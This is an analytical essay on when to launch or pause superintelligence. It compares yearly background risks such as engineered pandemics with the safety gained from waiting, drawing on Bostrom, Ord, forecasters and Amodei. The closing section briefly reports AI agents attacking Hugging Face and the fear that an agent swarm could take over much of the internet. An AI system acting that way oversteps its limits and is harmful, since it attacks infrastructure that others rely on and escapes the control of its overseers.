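A pause could make a later, more useful one less likely. Bostrom suggests that if it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to repeat it. If warnings are ignored and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave them could lose credibility, and badly written rules could burden safety teams with paperwork. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and he grants that a failed campaign for a pause might still increase funding for safety research. If only a limited delay is possible, the risk of wasting it is another reason to save it for the period just before launch.

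### One developer or all of them

The more careful developers are the most likely to pause, so a pause could give the lead to a more reckless one. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to stop training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's explanation began with the case of one developer pausing alone.

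How serious this is depends on how large the lead is and when the pause happens. Suppose the leading developer would launch at a risk of 20% and its rival at 30%. On Bostrom's schedule, a pause of 3.6 months just after AGI exists would cut the leader's risk to 13.9%. The pause would lower the overall risk as long as the chance of the rival launching first was below about 38%. A pause of the same length before AGI would cut the leader's risk only to 19.7%, and a 3% chance of the rival launching first would cancel the benefit.

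Bostrom finds a late pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months and says it is unclear who is ahead. A developer with a one-month lead could reduce a 20% risk only to about 18% before its rival caught up.

If every serious developer stopped together, none would lose its lead, and the pause could last longer. Anthropic now says the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. But Bostrom warns that a government ban with an exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, where outsiders would see less of it. A treaty that covered every country could avoid this, but the body enforcing it might become oppressive. Weak enforcement would leave development to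 states that refused to join or cheated.

A temporary ban could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Suppose a permanent ban would be a total loss, as the now-or-never argument implies. Then the early one-year ban that lowers AI risk from 20% to 19% is worthwhile only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 1 in 80. For the late one-year ban that lowers the risk to 11.4%, the limit is nearly 1 in 10. Anyone who thinks humanity could survive and do well without superintelligence would accept a higher chance in both cases.

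A more limited agreement would avoid some of these problems. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems came within reach, neither could safely pause alone. Bostrom suggests that both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. This would allow a late pause without a permanent enforcement authority, provided each side trusted the inspectors to find any large data centre the other had hidden.

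## Putting published estimates into the comparison

Someone deciding whether to delay superintelligence by a year needs to know how much safer that year has to make it. The break-even formula gives the answer once the safety gain, *s*, is alone on one side:

**required *s* = *f* × *h* × (1 − *r*)**

Waiting lowers total existential risk if AI transition risk falls by more than this amount during the year, and raises it if AI transition risk falls by less. Published estimates can stand in for *h* and *r*, but hardly anyone has published an estimate of *s*, so it helps to work out how large *s* must be for waiting to lower the total before debating its actual size.

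### What each set of estimates requires

Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics comes to 0.034% a year, and he puts the risk from AI at 10%. With full protection (*f* = 1), the required gain is 0.034% × 0.9, or about 0.03 percentage points a year. If a superintelligence built this year would carry a 10% risk, one built next year must carry a risk of about 9.97% or less for waiting to lower the total risk. Out of 10,000 worlds where development is delayed a year, an engineered pandemic ruins about three that would otherwise have done well, so the extra year of safety work has to save more than three.

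A superintelligence might remove other dangers too. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese adds Ord's estimates of 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks and 1 in 50 for "other" risks. With engineered pandemics included, the total is about 8% a century, or 0.09% a year, which raises the required gain to 0.08 points.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists the "other" category as nanotechnology, dystopias, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments, so Ord's estimate for nanotechnology can't exceed 1 in 50. Even if nanotechnology accounted for the whole category, pandemics and nanotechnology together would require a gain of only 0.05 points. McAleese's total also overstates the case for haste, because a superintelligence might not protect people from a dystopia and could help somebody create one.

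The table adds the 2008 Oxford survey, the 2022 forecasting tournament and Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. Williams quotes a 2021 Metaculus figure of 0.17% for a biological disaster that kills more than 95% of people by 2100. In a post on the tournament's AI forecasts, Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute quote a Metaculus figure of 1.9% for extinction by AI.

| Source of the estimates | Background hazard (*h*) | AI risk | Required yearly fall in AI risk | Required fall as a share of AI risk |
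|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, engineered pandemics | 0.034% | 10% | 0.031 points | 0.3% |
| Ord, pandemics and at most 1 in 50 for nanotechnology | 0.054% | 10% | 0.049 points | 0.5% |
| McAleese's total of Ord's figures | 0.088% | 10% | 0.079 points | 0.8% |
| Oxford survey, medians | 0.022% | 5% | 0.021 points | 0.4% |
| Tournament specialists | 0.013% | 3% | 0.012 points | 0.4% |
| Metaculus | 0.0022% | 1.9% | 0.0021 points | 0.1% |
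| Tournament superforecasters | 0.00013% | 0.38% | 0.00013 points | 0.03% |

Every row assumes full protection. The AI risks are the forecasters' own figures, and the yearly hazards are converted from their figures for longer periods. The two right-hand columns are calculations that none of the forecasters has endorsed.

The required falls in AI risk differ by a factor of about 600, but each is less than 1% of the current risk. So someone who accepts any one row, and expects a year of safety work to cut AI risk by 1% of its current level, should prefer to wait. People's guesses about safety progress are higher than that. Binder's example used 10% a year, Bostrom assumes 5% or 10% before AGI exists, and McAleese's fall of one percentage point from a starting risk of 50% is a 2% cut.

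The AI figures allow for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence in the period, but participants in the tournament's closing survey also estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI exists by 2070. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report medians of 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the AI specialists. With these estimates, the required fall is almost the same in percentage points but less than half as large as a share of AI risk.

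The pandemic rows also leave out nuclear war, which the superforecasters consider about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. Adding their medians for nuclear war and natural hazards makes their background hazard about nine times as high. The required fall is then 0.001 percentage points a year, or 0.3% of their AI risk, about the same share as with Ord's pandemic figure.

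### When AI is the larger danger

People sometimes reject the argument for haste just by comparing the two dangers. They point out that AI is several or many times as dangerous as biotechnology, and conclude that it makes no sense to increase the larger risk to escape the smaller one. McAleese makes a similar comparison when he writes that delay tends to lower total risk if AI risk is high relative to all other risks combined, and tends to raise it otherwise.

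The forecasters agree that AI is more dangerous than engineered pandemics, but they disagree about how much more. The estimated risk from AI is about 2.5 times as high in the Oxford survey, three times as high for Ord and the tournament's specialists, 11 times on Metaculus and 38 times for the superforecasters. Only the last two ratios are an order of magnitude or more.

The superforecasters' ratio also depends heavily on which of their estimates are used. Among the 78 who completed the closing survey, the median for extinction by AI was 0.225%, which gives a ratio of about 22. Williams reports that their estimate of extinction by an engineered pathogen was about ten times higher before the tournament than after it. If their AI estimate was roughly the same at both times, the earlier ratio was about four.

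The ratio changes again for catastrophes that people could survive. For an event that kills a tenth of humanity within five years, the superforecasters gave AI 2.13% and engineered pathogens 0.8%, a ratio of less than three. In *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, Mandel (2023) collected Metaculus forecasts from July 2023 of the cause of a global catastrophe, if one occurred. The forecasts gave AI 41%, biotechnology 27% and nanotechnology 3%. Mandel was studying how people perceive these risks and makes no claim about their true size. On those figures AI is only 1.5 times as likely as biotechnology to be the cause, but if half of AI catastrophes were permanent and only one in 100 biological ones were, AI would be 76 times as likely to cause a permanent loss.

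The ratio of AI risk to other risks can't by itself show whether to delay AI. If research can't make AI any safer, waiting only adds exposure to other hazards, even if AI is 100 times as dangerous as everything else. Waiting can also be right when AI is the smaller danger. Suppose engineered pandemics carry a 4% risk over the century and AI carries a 2% risk. Waiting a year adds an average of 0.04 percentage points of pandemic risk, so AI risk must fall by at least that much to make up for it. If research removes 5% of AI risk a year, the fall is 0.1 points, which is more than enough.

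Comparing the sizes of the two risks is misleading because the pandemic risk is spread over a century, while the AI risk comes from a single launch. A year's delay exposes people to about a hundredth of the century's pandemic risk, but a year of safety work can reduce the total AI risk. The ratio of the two risks still determines how much safety progress is needed to justify the delay. With an AI risk of 10% and full protection, the AI risk must fall each year by just under 1% of its value if pandemics are equally dangerous over the century, 0.3% if they are a third as dangerous, and 0.09% if they are a tenth as dangerous.

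The objection therefore works for someone who also believes that a year of waiting will bring at least this much progress. That belief is modest, but it doesn't follow from the ratio and needs its own defence.

McAleese provides the figures needed for this better argument. He notes that Ord's other human-made risks add up to about 8%, close to the 10% for AI, and concludes that faster AI might lower total risk if the other risks are higher than the AI risk or growing. He leans towards a short delay because he thinks AI is probably the largest single risk. But he also guesses that AI risk is 50% and falls by one percentage point a year, and a fall of only 0.044 points a year would offset the other risks. They would have to be about 23 times larger to reverse his preference for a short delay, so it hardly matters whether they total slightly more or less than the AI risk.

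### What would reverse the answer

How much the inputs have to change depends on how fast AI is getting safer. This table starts from Ord's pandemic hazard, his 10% AI risk and full protection. The last column assumes that AI risk keeps falling by the same percentage each year.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Background hazard above which haste is better | Compared with Ord's hazard | AI risk below which haste is better, at Ord's hazard |
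|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points (0.1% of itself) | 0.011% | A third | 25% |
| 0.1 points (1%) | 0.11% | 3.3 times | 3.3% |
| 0.5 points (5%) | 0.56% | 16 times | 0.7% |
| 1 point (10%) | 1.1% | 33 times | 0.3% |

In the top row haste is already the better choice, because safety work achieves less than the 0.03 points that Ord's figures require.

Supporters of haste usually have in mind a higher hazard, which could reverse the result. If nine-tenths of Ord's total falls within one decade, the hazard in that decade is 0.3% a year. Haste is then better if AI risk is falling by 0.1 percentage points a year, but not if it is falling by 0.5.

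Safety progress near zero has the same effect, and any harm the delay itself causes must be subtracted from that progress. Suppose a year's delay has a 1% chance of letting a developer take the lead whose AI carries five percentage points more risk. On average, this adds 0.05 percentage points of AI risk, which is more than the pandemic risk Ord estimates for a year. If pandemic risk is close to Ord's estimate, how people carry out a delay can therefore matter more than the pandemic risk.

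A very low AI risk also favours haste, because a year of research can't remove more risk than there is. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute quote the forecaster Fodor's estimate of a 0.0005% chance that AI causes extinction by 2120. Ord's annual hazard is nearly 70 times that, so anyone who believed both numbers should want superintelligence immediately.

Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If he has underestimated the pandemic risk and overestimated the AI risk, each by a factor of three, the required fall is 0.1 points a year, or 3% of the remaining AI risk. Bostrom's assumed 5% to 10% is still enough, but the 2% implied by McAleese's guess isn't. If both errors go the other way, the required fall is 0.008 points a year, and almost any progress is enough.

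*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* argues that a factor of three is far too precise for this subject, and that uncertainty of several orders of magnitude may still be appropriate. If Ord's figures are wrong by a factor of ten in the direction that favours haste, the hazard is 0.34% a year and the AI risk is 1%. A year's wait would then have to remove a third of all the AI risk to be worthwhile, which is more than anyone assumes for an ordinary year of research. The answer from Ord's figures therefore holds within his own margin of error, but not reliably beyond it.

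*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further, arguing that forecasts of extinction by AI are much too unreliable to be useful. That unreliability has a limited effect on the required gain. With Ord's pandemic hazard, raising *r* from the superforecasters' 0.38% to 50% only lowers the required gain from 0.034 to 0.017 points. An error in *h* changes the required gain proportionally, and an error in *s* can reverse the conclusion, so *h* and *s* most need better evidence.

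On Bostrom's assumed schedule, the safety gain from waiting falls to about 0.13 points a year some 16 years after AGI exists. That is still four times the gain needed to offset Ord's estimate of pandemic risk, so a person who accepted both and cared only about existential risk would still choose to wait.

### One case for haste and one for delay

The following inputs are invented, but each falls within the range of published guesses. In both cases a successful superintelligence removes 80% of the background hazard.

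The case for haste assumes that tools for making pathogens become widely available quickly and that the hazard reaches 0.3% a year. It also assumes that AI risk is already down to 5% and that researchers have solved the easier problems, so another year of work would remove only 0.1 percentage points. To justify waiting, the year would have to reduce AI risk by 0.8 × 0.3% × 0.95, or about 0.23 points, which is more than twice what it would achieve. Out of 10,000 worlds, about 13 more would do well by launching now than by waiting a year.

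The case for delay uses Ord's hazard of 0.034% a year, an AI risk of 10%, and a year of work that lowers AI risk by half a percentage point. To justify the delay, that work would need to lower AI risk by only 0.024 percentage points, about a twentieth of the assumed reduction. Out of 10,000 worlds, nearly 50 more would turn out well with a year's delay.

Exchanging the hazards shows which inputs each verdict depends on.

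| AI risk and safety progress | Hazard 0.034% a year | Hazard 0.3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Risk 10%, falling 0.5 points a year | Wait (0.024 points required) | Wait (0.22 points required) |
| Risk 5%, falling 0.1 points a year | Wait (0.026 points required) | Launch now (0.23 points required) |

Three of the four combinations favour waiting, but they may not be equally probable, so waiting isn't necessarily 75% likely to be right. The case for haste requires both a high hazard and slow safety progress. Someone with good evidence of a coming wave of engineered pathogens would also need to explain why another year of safety work would achieve so little, and show that the wave would fall in the year added by a delay.

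### Keeping each forecaster's figures together

A reader who trusts Ord on pandemics and the superforecasters on AI might combine Ord's hazard with the superforecasters' AI risk of 0.38%. The required fall is then 0.034 points a year, almost the same as in Ord's own result, but this is 9% of the AI risk instead of 0.3%, which is much harder to achieve. With the superforecasters' hazard and Ord's AI risk, the required fall is about 0.001% of the AI risk a year, so practically any progress would justify a delay. The required shares for these two mixed pairs differ by a factor of nearly 8,000. In the table of published estimates, where most pairs take both estimates from the same source, the largest required share is only about 25 times the smallest.

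The mixed pairs are extreme because, at least in the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics too. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates for every source of risk. This pattern may partly reflect general beliefs about how fragile civilisation is. A reader of the institute's announcement suggested that it might also reflect personality, since some people tend to feel that the world is dangerous and others that it is safe.

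If this is right, a forecaster's errors will partly cancel as long as both figures come from that forecaster. Suppose Ord's estimates for both pandemics and AI are ten times too high. The true pandemic hazard is then 0.0034% a year and the true AI risk is 1%. The required fall drops from 0.03 points to 0.003, but it hardly changes as a share of AI risk, because both figures shrink by the same factor. The errors may not cancel in this way if one figure comes from a pessimist and the other from an optimist.

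Even the estimates in a single row can come from different groups of people. The 1% for pandemics in the specialists' row comes from seven specialists in biological risk, while the 3% for AI comes from 29 specialists in AI. The Metaculus forecasts have the same problem, because a different group of users answered each question. As a result, the forecasts for the five causes that Mandel lists, which also include nuclear war at 33% and climate change at 5%, add up to 109%, which is impossible if each catastrophe has one main cause.

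Figures from different years aren't comparable either. Astral Codex Ten notes that the Metaculus estimate of a catastrophe caused by AI rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Someone who compared the new AI figure with an old pandemic figure would see a growing gap between the two dangers, even if the forecasters had also become more worried about pandemics. When the tournament's organisers asked a few participants again in May 2023, most didn't want to change their forecasts, so the superforecasters' two figures were probably still comparable then.

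A reader who can't decide which forecaster to trust can calculate the effect of waiting from each one's complete set of figures, then average the results, weighting each by how likely that forecaster is to be right. Suppose a year of research removes 2% of whatever AI risk there is. A year's delay then lowers total risk by about 0.17 percentage points on Ord's figures for pandemics and AI, and by about 0.007 points on the superforecasters' figures. Even if the reader thinks the superforecasters are nine times as likely to be right, Ord's figures account for about 70% of the average benefit, because if he is right there is far more risk to remove.

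## Counting only the people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from age-related and other medical problems. These deaths have hardly mattered in the comparison so far because they don't threaten humanity's future. On a person-affecting view, they are the main harm of waiting. If superintelligence could cure ageing, a year's delay would deny some 62 million people the chance of a much longer life. Ord's yearly risk of 0.034% from engineered pandemics would add an expected 2.7 million deaths.

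Recoverable catastrophes also count for more if only the people alive today matter. In the Oxford survey, the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills at least a billion people was 0.11%. Multiplying that by a 1% chance that the damage would be permanent gave 0.0011%. If we count only people alive today, we instead multiply the 0.11% by the share of them who would die, roughly an eighth, and get 0.014%.

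Counting only people alive today also changes what counts as an AI catastrophe. If an AI took permanent control but let everyone live long, pleasant lives, that would be an existential catastrophe, yet people alive today might lose little. Bostrom therefore measures AI risk by deaths, and notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

### Forty years against 1,400

The simplest model in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligence is launched, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries.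 The average life would then last about 1,400 years.

If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. In terms of yearly death rates, the same result is:

highest AI risk = 1 − (death rate after a successful launch / death rate without superintelligence)

The two death rates are 0.071% and 2.5%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

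Bostrom wrote in the forum discussion of his paper that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. The model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below that level. He also said he had picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily.

### What protection from catastrophes adds

Bostrom doesn't separate the benefit of preventing catastrophes from the benefit of curing ageing, but they are easy to separate using his formula. The calculations here, which are not Bostrom's, apply the formula to Ord's pandemic hazard.

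Suppose a successful superintelligence removes the 0.034% hazard and does nothing about ageing or ordinary disease. The yearly death rate falls from 2.5% to 2.466%, so the AI risk could be as high as 0.034 / 2.5, or about 1.4%, without shortening the average life. Now suppose it cures ageing but leaves the pandemic hazard unchanged.

| What a successful superintelligence does | Average remaining life | Highest AI risk |
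|---|---|---|
| Cuts the death rate to 0.071%, as Bostrom assumes | 1,400 years | 97% |
| The same, but the pandemic hazard remains | 950 years | 96% |
| Removes only the pandemic hazard | 40.5 years | 1.4% |

Nearly all of the 97% therefore comes from life extension. Protection from pandemics alone would add about six and a half months to the average life. If that were the only benefit, launching at Ord's AI risk of 10% would shorten the average life by about three and a half years.

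Including pandemics that humanity survives would raise the limit by only about 0.6 percentage points, based on the 0.014% from the Oxford survey. Protection alone would justify a 10% AI risk only if superintelligence removed a 0.25% yearly risk of death for the average person, which is about seven times Ord's hazard and equivalent to 20 million deaths a year.

Bostrom's 97% is therefore not evidence that the danger of pandemics justifies haste. He mentions defence against new bioweapons among the benefits of superintelligence, but his result would be almost the same without that benefit. Protection is worth less here than in the now-or-never argument because people alive today will die within decades anyway. Even a small hazard matters enormously for future generations if it would otherwise last forever.

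### Waiting for a safer launch

Launching now and never launching aren't the only choices, so Bostrom next lets AI risk fall by a constant fraction each year. His model implies a break-even condition much like the earlier one. If *m* is the yearly death rate, another year's wait raises average life expectancy when

*s* > *m*(1 − *r*) − 0.07%

A fraction *m* of people die during the year and lose their chance of a very long life. The small final term accounts for the year of ordinary life everyone else gets before the gamble, since one year is about 0.07% of 1,400.

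With an AI risk of 10% and Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, AI risk has to fall by about 2.2 percentage points during the year to justify waiting. That is roughly 70 times the 0.03 points needed to offset Ord's pandemic hazard.

However, 2.5% is much too high for the coming year. The model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, but most people have decades left, and old people die at much higher rates. In reality, 62 million people die each year, less than 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, the required fall is about 0.6 points, so the model overstates the harm of a short delay at least threefold. The error shrinks for longer delays, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

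The difference in death rates can reverse the advice on whether to wait. If safety work over the next year cuts the risk from 10% to 9%, that is too little to justify waiting in Bostrom's model, but more than enough at the actual death rate.

The answer also depends on age. Healthy 20-year-olds already have the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so for them almost any safety progress justifies waiting another year. For someone with a 10% chance of dying this year, the wait is justified only if it lowers a 10% AI risk by nearly nine points. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that a policy giving them extra weight would shorten the best delay.

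### Discounting and reluctance to gamble

Bostrom then allows for people who value distant years less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. A 1,400-year life is worth about 33 present years, against 18 for an ordinary 40-year one. This lowers the limit on AI risk from 97% to about 44% when the choice is between launching now and never launching.

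People may also dislike gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this with a figure from health economics that makes a doubled life about 1.7 times as valuable. Someone who valued life this way would want at least a 60% chance of winning. Without discounting, this reluctance lowers the 97% limit only to about 93%.

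The table shows the delays Bostrom finds best when AI risk falls each year by 10% of its level the year before. Each column after the second keeps the assumptions of the previous column and adds one more.

| AI risk today | Length of life only | 3% discount rate | Life twice as good after success | Reluctance to gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
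| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

Even the cautious people in the last column launch with about a 21% chance that everyone dies if they start at a 50% risk and wait 8.4 years. If future generations count fully and Ord's pandemic hazard is the only reason to hurry, the same rate of safety progress means waiting until the risk falls to about 0.3%.

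The promise of a better life favours an earlier launch up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and the same safety progress, even an infinitely good life wouldn't justify launching immediately at a risk above about 34%, because a better life also gives people more reason to improve their chance of living to receive it.

### If the death rate changes before launch

The death rate could rise or fall around the time AGI arrives, and Bostrom uses his schedule of safety progress to test both possibilities. The figures below assume that AGI already exists and could be launched today.

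| AI risk when AGI first exists | Death rate stays at 2.5% | Doubles to 5% | Falls to 0.07% | Falls to 0.07%, discount rate 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 2.9 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 18 years | 33.8 years |

The column in which the death rate doubles is the closest these models get to the argument about pandemics. The extra 2.5% a year is about 200 million deaths, more than 70 times Ord's hazard. But at a starting risk of 50%, doubling the death rate doesn't change the best delay.

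A cure for ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence would weaken the case for haste much more. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They might then sensibly wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, because their risk of dying during the wait would be no higher than it is over about ten years at today's rates.

A reader in the paper's forum discussion complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is. The complaint is fair, since he models safety progress in great detail and admits that such a breakthrough could push the best launch date back considerably. Another reader raised cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said that very few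 people sign up for cryonics and that longevity research has been slow.

### Häggström's objections

Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations to a later analysis, which he told forum readers "might never get done". He also writes that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. He doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible mixture of views.

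The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks these disclaimers let Bostrom avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, which here means promoting the bold claim that the world should hurry and retreating, when challenged, to the modest claim that hurrying follows from certain assumptions. The accusation is partly fair. Bostrom's title and opening pages make the restriction to existing people clear. But he also says flatly that building superintelligence is like surgery for a fatal condition, and readers could easily repeat that without the restriction.

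Häggström's most obvious objection is that the paper leaves out everyone who might live in the future. Even modest concern for them changes the results greatly. In the forum discussion, a reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a delay of 8 months is best for them personally and gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they accepted a life expectancy of 1,008 years, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%.

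Häggström also objects that Bostrom's models ignore what people want. Bostrom considers concern for relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier one to save their grandparents. Häggström replies that this covers only people already born, and that he cares about later generations too. His objection applies even if only existing people count, because many of them want humanity to continue and extinction would defeat that wish.

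People disagree about how much the public wants to count only the people alive today. One participant in the forum discussion pointed out that governments plan to store nuclear waste safely for hundreds of years. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on current citizens and leave debts to later ones. Another participant cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people who were asked about human extinction in the simplest way did not find it uniquely bad. This evidence suggests that people put themselves and their families first, but not that they would risk everyone's life to live much longer. Häggström expects, without citing a survey, that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life.

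His last objection is that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He thinks requiring everyone's consent is probably asking too much, since it would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. When a forum reader raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the odds. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but not of an AI company acting on the result without consent.

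Another forum reader noticed that the simplest model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, if survivors live equally long in both cases. The reader thought most people would find the second option horrifying, even though anyone who cares at all about the future should prefer it, because it guarantees survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied with two moral considerations that the simplest model leaves out. Deliberately killing a random group may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance isn't, and some people object to such unequal outcomes.

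### The defence of haste for present people

One participant in the forum discussion defended faster AI development for the sake of people alive today, arguing that a pause would gravely harm billions of them, including readers' own parents, by delaying medical progress. The participant rejected the usual reply that future generations matter more, because giving significant moral weight to each of the more than 10²³ people who might one day exist would make everyone alive today count for almost nothing. The participant would refuse to accept such an ethics even if AI were riskier than it seemed.

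Another reader objected that a delayed cure is a lost benefit rather than a harm. The participant answered that stopping a surgeon at gunpoint harms the patient, and that government rules that forcibly delay AI medicine are similar. The distinction may matter when assigning blame, but the same number of people die either way.

A better objection is that faster AI might kill the same people it might benefit. The participant conceded that the case for acceleration depends largely on AI risk being low. Under the break-even condition, at the actual death rate and an AI risk of 1%, a year of safety work would have to remove about 70% of that risk to justify the wait, so someone who cares only about people alive today has a strong reason to hurry. If the risk is 20%, removing less than 3% of it would justify waiting.

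## Checking arguments for and against haste

People who argue in public about the speed of AI development seldom give a yearly hazard or a safety gain. Readers have to work out which inputs are missing from an argument, and six questions help with that.

1. Which danger does the argument mean, and how likely is it in a single year? Nobody can weigh a danger against a year's delay without a yearly figure.
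2. Would the danger exist without AI? If AI creates it, it belongs with the costs of building AI.
3. Would the loss be permanent, or could humanity recover?
4. Would AI remove the danger in time, or help attackers first?
5. How much AI risk does haste add? The answer is the yearly fall in the risk, not its total size.
6. Is the alternative to stop for ever, or to wait a while?

The same questions test arguments for slowing down, whose supporters also need to say what the delay would cost.

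### Bostrom's case and his list of failed pauses

At the start of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom restates the old argument that without superintelligence, humanity stays exposed to an existential risk that will probably grow as powerful technologies other than AI emerge. A well-aligned superintelligence could help people avoid war and counter new bioweapons. These dangers would exist without AI and some could be permanent, but he gives no yearly probability for them. Anyone who quotes the passage to show that bioweapons justify haste needs such a probability, although Bostrom's own results don't, because they come almost entirely from curing ageing.

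Later in the paper he lists 14 ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Only one mentions other catastrophes. A pause would prolong the world's exposure to risks from existing AI and to risks unrelated to AI, both of which better AI might have reduced. This is the background hazard, and it is a real harm, but he doesn't put a number on it, so readers can't tell whether it is the largest item on the list or the smallest. On Ord's figures for pandemics and AI, it comes to about three worlds in 10,000 for a year's pause.

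Four of the other items are risks of campaigning, which would exist even if nobody paused. A campaign might discredit the people who called for a pause, alert rival states to AI's strategic importance, push some supporters into violence, or lead AI companies to unite against safety researchers. These are reasons to campaign carefully, but they don't change the break-even hazard. Another item might change it. Bostrom suggests that a pause could cause a recession in which people come to see the world as a fight over limited resources. If that made a major war more likely, the delay would increase the hazard as well as prolong it.

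Because the world may become more dangerous once systems just short of AGI exist, he concludes that any pause after that point should be fairly short. This is sensible advice for people who already have such systems, since they face the danger whatever they decide. It is not a reason to reach that point sooner, yet his summary of the paper's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", recommends a fast approach as well as a short pause. The calculations that favour a fast approach assume the death rate stays constant until launch, while those with a rising death rate treat the arrival date of AGI as fixed. Neither set counts the preparation people would lose by entering the dangerous period early.

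### Amodei before he wanted to slow down

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in a data centre around 2027. He treats AI as increasing the risk of a biological attack, a danger that people who want AI sooner often cite as a reason for haste. Today a person who could make a plague is probably a highly trained biologist with a career to lose, and most people who would like to kill at random lack the skill or the discipline. An AI that patiently guided them through each step would make up for that lack.

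Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one over a few years, potentially killing millions or more. He gives no yearly probability. Humanity would recover from most attacks of that size. Mirror life is the danger he describes that might do permanent harm. In 2024, scientists thought somebody could plausibly create it within one to a few decades, and Amodei fears that an AI far more capable than today's could find a way much sooner.

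Some of his evidence is open to question. He reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 showed models perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. The randomised laboratory trial from the same summer is consistent with a doubling but not a tripling, at least for beginners.

Amodei is pessimistic on the fourth question, whether AI would remove the danger in time. He lists faster vaccines, air purification and early detection, but warns against expecting too much from them, because attackers have an advantage over defenders in biology. In his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argued that even a data centre full of geniuses would have to wait for biological experiments to run. His long discussion of pandemics therefore gives little support to the case for building AI sooner to protect against them.

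The essay nevertheless rejects slowing down as untenable, on the grounds that if companies in democratic countries slowed, authoritarian states would keep going. This argument is about whether a delay is feasible, and it leaves open whether one would be worthwhile. The essay favors starting with limited rules, mainly on transparency, and adding stronger ones if the evidence of danger grows.

### An extra year or two

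By September, Amodei had changed his mind about the pace. His two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* are that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs had already raised the idea in an open letter, which says that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). Having that option has few drawbacks until somebody uses it, so the signatories could agree without settling how long a delay should last.

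Amodei does propose to use the time a delay would provide, and he says more than most people about what it would achieve. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his four priorities: better-run operations, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. He also suggests checkpoints, where a model that reaches a certain level of capability can't go further until its developer shows that it has particular safety properties. The length of the delay would then depend on evidence. But he says only that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk, without giving a figure that anyone could check.

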